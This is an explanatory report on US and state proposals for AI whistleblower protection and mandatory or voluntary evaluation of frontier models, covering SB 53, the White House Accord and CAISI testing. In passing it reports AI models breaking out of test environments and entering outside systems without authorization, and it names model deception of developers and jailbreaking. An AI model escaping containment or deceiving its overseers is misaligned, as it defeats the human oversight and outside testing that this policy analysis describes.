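# Whistleblower protection for AI workers and mandatory evaluation of frontier AI models

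## The two proposals and the gap in existing law

Whistleblower protection for AI workers and mandatory evaluation of AI models are two kinds of law meant to check the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing workers who report dangers, while mandatory evaluation requires companies to let outsiders test their models. California and the European Union have enacted rules that touch on both subjects, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills on each.

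Both proposals start from the problem that a developer (the company that trains and controls a model) knows far more about the model's dangers than outsiders do. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), listing what the companies know and the public does not: what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how large the risks of different harms are. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Coons, 2025), Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, gave much the same reason for sponsoring the bill.

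The imbalance makes it hard to decide what the law should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's AI law into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislatures may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. More evidence would ease the dilemma, but much of the expertise needed to produce it is inside the companies.

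Whistleblower law lets information about a model's risks come out through people who already have it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks, and that fear of reprisal can keep them quiet. Under mandatory evaluation, a government body or an approved tester examines the model directly, without relying on employees to come forward, and the developer must hand over whatever the examination requires. Under one Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds).

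Each route misses problems that the other can catch. An employee can report that managers buried a test result or described it falsely, which a test of the model alone would not reveal. But the report depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to risk their job. An evaluation takes place whether or not anyone inside is worried, but testers will find only what they look for and what their access lets them see. Bullock and Arnold expect whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however good the government's other tools become. They compare AI to securities trading, where the regulator still gets valuable information from insiders even though the field is thoroughly regulated.

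Neither whistleblower protection nor mandatory evaluation does much good unless somebody can act on what it reveals. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a drafting guide from advocates of stronger protection, consider an agency with the power to act to be as important as the protections themselves.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Statutes need a more precise definition, and each sets its own. The AI Risk Evaluation Act and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, both set the threshold by training compute, at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train the model.

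Evaluation means testing a model to learn what dangerous things it can do or tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. A tester might try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules (known as jailbreaking) and then see whether it will plan a cyberattack. An audit is an outside check on whether a company follows its own safety rules or those set by law. Auditors may run evaluations, but they can do much of their work from documents and interviews.

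The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) describes whistleblowers as employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. In the debate about AI, the term includes anyone who reports workplace wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, because the worker may be a contractor and the danger may break no law. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer from punishing the worker for making it.

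Retaliation is the punishment of a whistleblower, most obviously by dismissal. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill Coons sponsors with the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, also lists demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment.

### What existing law protects

American workers need such laws more than most because of a doctrine called employment at will. According to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, the law in every state except Montana presumes that an employer may dismiss a worker for no reason or for any reason that is not illegal. In most other countries, an employer needs cause. An American fired for raising a concern therefore has no claim unless a contract or a specific rule makes the dismissal unlawful.

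Courts have made exceptions. The most widespread covers dismissals that violate a state's public policy, according to a research note by the Connecticut General Assembly (2001). OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that an AI worker fired for disclosing a serious risk might win on this ground. But the worker has to decide whether to speak long before a judge decides what public policy requires, and a law meant to encourage people to come forward has to give them some assurance beforehand.

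No single federal statute gives AI workers this protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 has the right test. It protects employees who report illegality or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and they need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. But the Act covers employees, former employees and job applicants in most of the executive branch, and does not cover private companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

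A separate statute, mentioned in that report's footnotes but often left out of summaries of the gap, gives employees of federal contractors and grantees similar protection, including for reports of substantial and specific dangers. A developer that sells its models to federal agencies may well be covered, so the gap is probably narrower than it first appears. It is less clear how far the statute would protect an employee who warns about a model unrelated to the government's contract.

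For everyone else in the private sector, protection depends on the subject of the complaint. OSHA, the Labor Department's safety agency, enforces the anti-retaliation rules of some two dozen laws. Its list of them, *Statutes*, covers subjects from asbestos and pipelines to food safety and tax, but not AI. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that tech workers have no whistleblower statute of their own. They can try to use other laws where the facts fit, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers workplace safety, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. A researcher who thinks a model could help somebody make a biological weapon would have difficulty presenting this as a workplace hazard or an accounting fraud.

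The patchwork exists because Congress has protected one group of workers at a time. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the financial laws came after disasters, and they want Congress to act on AI before one happens. Protecting private-sector workers who report a danger as such would not be new. According to Bullock and Arnold, railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions" already have this protection.

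State law fills only part of the gap. Most state whistleblower statutes protect workers only when they report a violation of law. Accounts differ on how many states go further. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception, but two of them, Ganz and Koch, had written of "a few states" a month earlier. The answer makes little difference to many AI workers. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold called California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, and it covers only violations of law.

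They give an example of the gap in existing law. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors' latest models. A routine internal evaluation shows that, with some jailbreaking, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, and it publicly misstates the test results. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a crime in this conduct, but before one, it is highly uncertain whether the conduct is illegal. An employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency would have uncertain legal recourse.

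Something close to the hypothetical has since happened. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk and warned a government body.

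The gap has narrowed since Bullock and Arnold wrote, though. California's SB 53, enacted later in 2025, protects reports of a catastrophic risk even where the company has broken no other law. The threshold is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attacks in the hypothetical would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, well short of that figure.

SB 53 also expands whistleblower protection indirectly, because every duty that a statute places on developers makes some dangerous conduct illegal, and ordinary whistleblower laws already protect reports of illegal conduct. A mandatory evaluation law would have the same effect, since hiding a result from the evaluators would become a violation that an employee could report. The case for a separate AI whistleblower law is therefore strongest where there are few rules, and it seems to weaken somewhat as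 rules are added. It would not disappear, because legislators cannot write rules against dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

An open letter published on June 4, 2024 brought wide public attention to the complaint that the law protects the wrong reports. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. Eleven of the letter's thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six people signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

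The signers worried about risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. Hilton and colleagues wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of these risks "are not yet regulated". Confidentiality agreements also barred employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

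The letter put its requests to the companies and not to legislatures. It asked them to commit to four principles:

1. A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
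3. It would support a culture of open criticism, including criticism in public, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signers accepted that employees should raise concerns there first.

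The letter's thirteen signatures, most of them from one company, cannot show how common the fear of retaliation is in the industry, and the letter describes no particular danger that a confidentiality agreement had kept hidden. But anyone could check its legal point against the statutes, and in June 2024 it was largely correct. Bullock and Arnold credit the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to persuade lawmakers that new legislation was necessary. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate eleven months after the letter.

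### Where the main measures stand

Members of Congress have mostly put the two ideas in separate bills. The whistleblower bill does not require testing, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does not protect workers, although Hawley also sponsors the whistleblower bill. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a broad proposal from June 2026, did include whistleblower provisions. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does not include any, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

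The two Senate bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking pages *S. 1792* and *S. 2938*. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. To move faster, Grassley and Coons have also proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that contains nearly the same whistleblower protections. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

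The states have moved further. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the Office of Rep. Trahan lists all three among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Federal bill | Workers |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Federal bill | Evaluation |
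| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Evaluation |
| SB 53, California | Law | Both; developers assess their own models |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law | Evaluation, in a framework similar to SB 53's; the state's general whistleblower law covers workers |
| SB 315, Illinois | Law | Evaluation, in a framework similar to SB 53's |
| EU AI Act | Law | Both |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Evaluation, through outside auditors |

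## What the federal government now asks AI companies to do voluntarily

While these bills are pending in Congress, the federal government relies on companies' promises. Six companies have pledged to set up safety controls and hire outside auditors. Five developers have agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. A separate framework from the summer of 2026 invites developers to show security agencies any model with advanced hacking abilities before releasing it. Companies can legally decline to take part in any of these efforts.

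### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that surpass people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House has since listed xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

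The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from getting into outside computer systems in unintended ways.
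2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about outside systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

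The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then announced five, listed in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last deadline is less firm, because the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

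These dates make the pledge easier to check, but they mostly apply to setup. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Press accounts of the Accord and of the December statement also don't include a definition of a frontier model, qualifications for auditors, or rules on what an auditor must see or publish.

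Large companies have their financial accounts checked in a similar way, by internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the outside auditor of a listed American company works to published accounting standards, and a regulator inspects audit firms. The Accord came with no such standards or regulator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when each company picks its own auditor.

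The four layers and the December dates, as reported, do not cover workers who raise concerns. An employee could presumably take a concern to the internal team or the board committee, but in the Accord the companies do not promise to protect anyone who does, or to open a channel to the government. This omission is serious because an auditor who examines the controls might never hear of internal safety warnings unless somebody feels safe enough to mention them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

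Breaking the Accord is not illegal, so it also does not widen whistleblower protection indirectly, as a statute with the same content would. A worker who reported that the company's outside audit was a sham would need some other legal ground for protection.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Five companies have made testing agreements with CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which government evaluators examine the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements in August 2024, under the Biden administration, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, were not among the five.

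NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the newer agreements, describes testing models both before public release and after deployment. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, rather than only how well it refuses. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased.

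CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

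CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and it would be hard to tell without published results.

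When NIST announced the May agreements, it did not say how long they last or on what terms either side may end them. The agreements are voluntary, though, and nothing in the announcement suggests that a company could not leave.

### The executive order on testing before release

In June 2026 Trump ordered a second testing scheme, run mainly by the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify.

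The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organizations that receive it early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or government clearance for new models.

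The 30-day period appears to be a compromise. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme is narrower than the Accord or CAISI's work because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

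The voluntary testing framework is also largely secret. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to classify the tests, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and developers who wanted to train a model to the test. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the procedure, such as when a developer should come forward and what happens after a worrying result.

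In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the related objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities, and because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu concedes that adding an assessor would take more time and resources. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

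### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Companies' record on earlier pledges gives some indication of whether these requests will work. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models (testing them by attacking them), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

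Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs separately. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

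The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, at 83%, and Apple worst, at 13%. Five of the Accord's six signers were in the study, and their scores suggest how differently companies can treat the same promise:

| Accord signer | Score on the 2023 commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
| xAI | Not a signer in 2023 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the average over three indicators could not reach 22.9% with eleven companies on zero and none on full marks.

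Some of the indicators are directly relevant to what the government is asking for now. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller company, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, which the Accord's internal safety teams will also need.

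These scores measure only what companies disclosed. Most of the commitments did not require a company to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they protect model weights, so a company may have kept a commitment on which it scored zero. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, and the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also taking steps in the opposite direction.

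The effect of the pledge itself is even harder to determine. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The first companies to sign also did better than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. One indicator would be weak evidence, but the overall pattern is at least consistent with companies doing most where the promised conduct already suited them.

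Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge as much as the companies. The wording was often vague, and nobody was responsible for monitoring what the companies did or informing the public. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfillment, and that companies publish a report on their actions under each commitment, for example six months after signing. The Accord's December dates partly meet the first recommendation, but the announced terms include no public report.

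### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

A company can also withdraw a promise openly. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

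This was Anthropic's own policy, not a pledge to the government, so changing it broke no agreement. The company's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. But the same reasoning applies to any burdensome promise that competitors have not made, and it would be a reason to drop such promises just when they began to matter. Wang and colleagues argue that measures requiring coordinated action are less likely to succeed if they are voluntary. A law that bound every developer would solve much of this problem, but not the part that comes from competitors beyond its reach, such as those in China.

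Supporters of voluntary policies can answer that Anthropic was able to correct what it had come to see as a mistake. If Congress had written the same pause into law in 2023, changing it would have taken another act of Congress.

### Standards, checks, penalties and withdrawal

To compare these arrangements with a law, it helps to ask who sets the standard, who checks that companies meet it, what happens if they don't, and whether they can withdraw.

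Under the Accord, the companies set the standard. They have agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. The NSA sets the standard under the executive order and keeps it secret. Neither arrangement gives outsiders a written standard for judging a company's conduct.

Under the Accord, an auditor hired by the company and a committee of the company's board do the checking. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. CAISI's evaluators are more independent of the developers, but they see only what the developers agree to show them.

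A company that breaches the Accord faces no fine or order. Basu reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that did less than it promised would mainly risk embarrassment and the White House's displeasure, though if it lied about its compliance, it might face claims that it had deceived customers or investors.

That displeasure may influence developers. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and reversed the request in October 2026. The request had no legal force, but it evidently mattered enough to need reversing. Informal pressure serves the sitting president's policy, however, which in this case had been to discourage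 outside testing.

As far as the published terms show, companies can withdraw from all three arrangements. The government can change its practices almost as easily, as it did when CAISI stopped publishing.

### The case for the voluntary approach

The Accord's defenders can point first to its speed. The companies signed it in September and accepted deadlines within about four months of signing, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

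Flexibility is probably a better argument for voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues criticize these measures but accept that they let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. NIST likewise describes its agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. A statute that prescribed particular tests could be out of date before the first report was due.

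The strongest evidence for the voluntary approach is the access it has given CAISI. Developers have shared unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five without any law requiring them. A company compelled by law might contest each request and hand over only the minimum. But a statute could set a minimum for every developer, including those that have signed nothing, and still leave CAISI free to negotiate for more.

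The Accord's signers accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. On that view, the voluntary period is a trial, which is sensible because, as Wang and colleagues note, there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better. But Congress can learn from the trial only if it sees the results. CAISI's reports are currently unpublished, and the companies have not promised to release their auditors' findings.

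## Deciding which workers and which warnings are protected

The Accord and CAISI's testing agreements do not protect workers who raise concerns, so that protection has to come from a statute. The statute must define which workers and which warnings it protects. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's SB 53 do this in nearly opposite ways. The federal bill would cover almost any worker and many kinds of warning. SB 53's new protections cover only a small group of employees at a few companies and, unless the company has broken the law, only warnings of enormous harm.

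### Which workers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays one of these people for work, regardless of the employer's size or whether it develops AI. The bill covers dangers from the use of AI as well as its development, so a nurse who warned about a hospital's diagnostic system would have the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI. But it excludes common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

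Covering former workers matters because people often speak out after leaving. Eight of the thirteen signers of the "Right to Warn" letter were former employees. A company can still hurt someone who has left, for example by blacklisting them. The bill forbids retaliation both during and after employment.

Some people with useful knowledge would still have no protection. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would not cover an unpaid adviser. It also doesn't mention job applicants, whom the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers.

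Outside testers are a harder case. If a developer hires an evaluation firm and one of the firm's employees reports a danger to the government, the firm could not legally punish that employee. But the developer does not pay the employee, so it could argue that it is not the employer and is therefore free to insist that the firm take them off the project. If Congress also made outside evaluation mandatory, more of the best-informed people would be in this position. A drafter who wants both laws should cover outside testers explicitly.

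SB 53's worker provisions apply only to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or started to. Within those companies, section 1107 of the California Labor Code limits the new protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
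- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

This definition covers safety researchers, security staff and probably their managers. It seems to exclude most of the engineers who train the models, along with product managers, lawyers and salespeople, although any of them might come across a suppressed test result. It does not mention contractors or former employees. Some employees would find it hard to tell whether they qualify, such as an engineer who maintains the servers on which the safety team runs its tests. That engineer would have to guess before speaking up, and could be fired if they wrongly assumed they were protected.

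The definition became this narrow late in the legislative process, when amendments reduced the number of eligible workers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill dates a major set of Assembly amendments to September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before SB 53 became law. The bill's supporters had a reason to keep it modest, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, the year before. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

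"Illusion" is too strong a word for the result, though. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves the state's general whistleblower statute intact and confirms that employees outside the covered group may use it to report violations of SB 53 itself. Those violations include some of the conduct that people worry about most. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow the safety frameworks they publish.

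An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company lied about such a risk can therefore report it with legal protection. But the engineer has no protection for reporting that the company is doing something extremely dangerous if the company is acting legally and hasn't lied about it. The "Right to Warn" signers complained about this gap, and SB 53 leaves it open for most employees of frontier developers.

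### Which warnings

The simplest test is whether the worker reported a violation of law. Employers and workers can apply it fairly predictably, but the worker has to connect the danger to a statute, and for many AI dangers there is none.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act includes this test and goes further. It protects reports of an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

- any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed during it
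- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill does not define "substantial" or "specific". In ordinary English, a danger is substantial if the harm would be serious, and specific if the worker can point to an identifiable problem rather than a general unease about AI. The phrase comes from the law for federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read it to require employees to foresee a catastrophe before speaking. The bill adds national security to the older law's public health and safety, so it more easily covers, for example, a warning about a model's hacking abilities.

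The bill protects a report that somebody failed to respond appropriately to a danger, whereas the federal employees' law protects a report of the danger itself. If a researcher discovers that a model can help design a pathogen and tells a manager the same afternoon, the company has not yet failed to respond, and its lawyers could argue that the report does not qualify. A court would probably read the bill generously, since it expressly protects reports to supervisors, but the drafter could remove the argument by protecting reports of the danger as well as reports of the failure.

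The bill's violation test also covers only federal law. A worker who told a federal agency that a developer had broken SB 53 would have to rely on the danger test, or on California's own protections.

The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or otherwise. The worker does not have to show that anybody is in danger or that the company broke a law. An engineer could report, for example, that hundreds of people could copy a model's weights without leaving a record. The case for a special rule is that a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. The definition is broad in that almost any security flaw could contribute to a theft, but it covers only people acquiring a model, not a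 model getting out of the place where its developer meant to keep it.

SB 53 uses a much stricter test for dangers. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The risk has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It is foreseeable and material.
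2. The harm would be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.
3. The harm would come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

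The words "single incident" would exclude a chatbot that harmed vulnerable users one at a time, however many it harmed, and a model that stole a little from each of a million bank accounts in unconnected thefts. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so an employee worried about a lawful military use of a model could not rely on it.

SB 53's worker provisions cover more models than the rest of the law. The duties to publish frameworks and report on models apply to models above the 10²⁶ threshold, but a covered employee can warn about any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including one below that threshold.

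### Reasonable belief

Both measures protect workers who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. The federal bill covers information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or a security vulnerability, and SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe". The usual test is whether somebody with the same knowledge and training could have come to the same conclusion. A worker who made an honest mistake about a test result would be protected, but not one who passed on a baseless rumor.

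Luskin describes the federal bill as requiring only that workers act in good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, and a sincere belief can be unreasonable. SB 53, however, accepts a good-faith belief for employees' reports through a large developer's anonymous internal process. This makes sense because a mistaken report does less damage there.

It is less clear what counts as a reasonable belief when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. A developer could find respected scientists who think a given fear is overblown, and the worker could find others who share it. This probably helps the worker, since a court would hesitate to call a belief unreasonable if prominent researchers hold it. But it helps more in showing that AI can be dangerous in general than in showing that a particular model is dangerous now, and the second matters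 more because of the word "specific". On that point, test results and written warnings from colleagues would count for more than an expert's opinion about the future.

### Other bills and state laws

The House discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, covers the same workers as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law only. A cross-reference also protects any disclosure covered by the whistleblower statute for federal employees, which includes disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Congress wrote that statute for government employees, so a company could argue that it does not cover a private employee's report. Writing the danger test into the bill in full would be safer.

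The draft also omits national security dangers unless they also threaten public safety, and it has no separate category for security vulnerabilities. But it would give frontier developers new federal duties, including outside audits, so its violation test would cover more than the same test does today.

S. 1792 as introduced already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit Grassley and Coons's defense-bill amendment with extending protection to them. The amendment could pass sooner because Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, whereas S. 1792 must first get through the Senate's labor committee.

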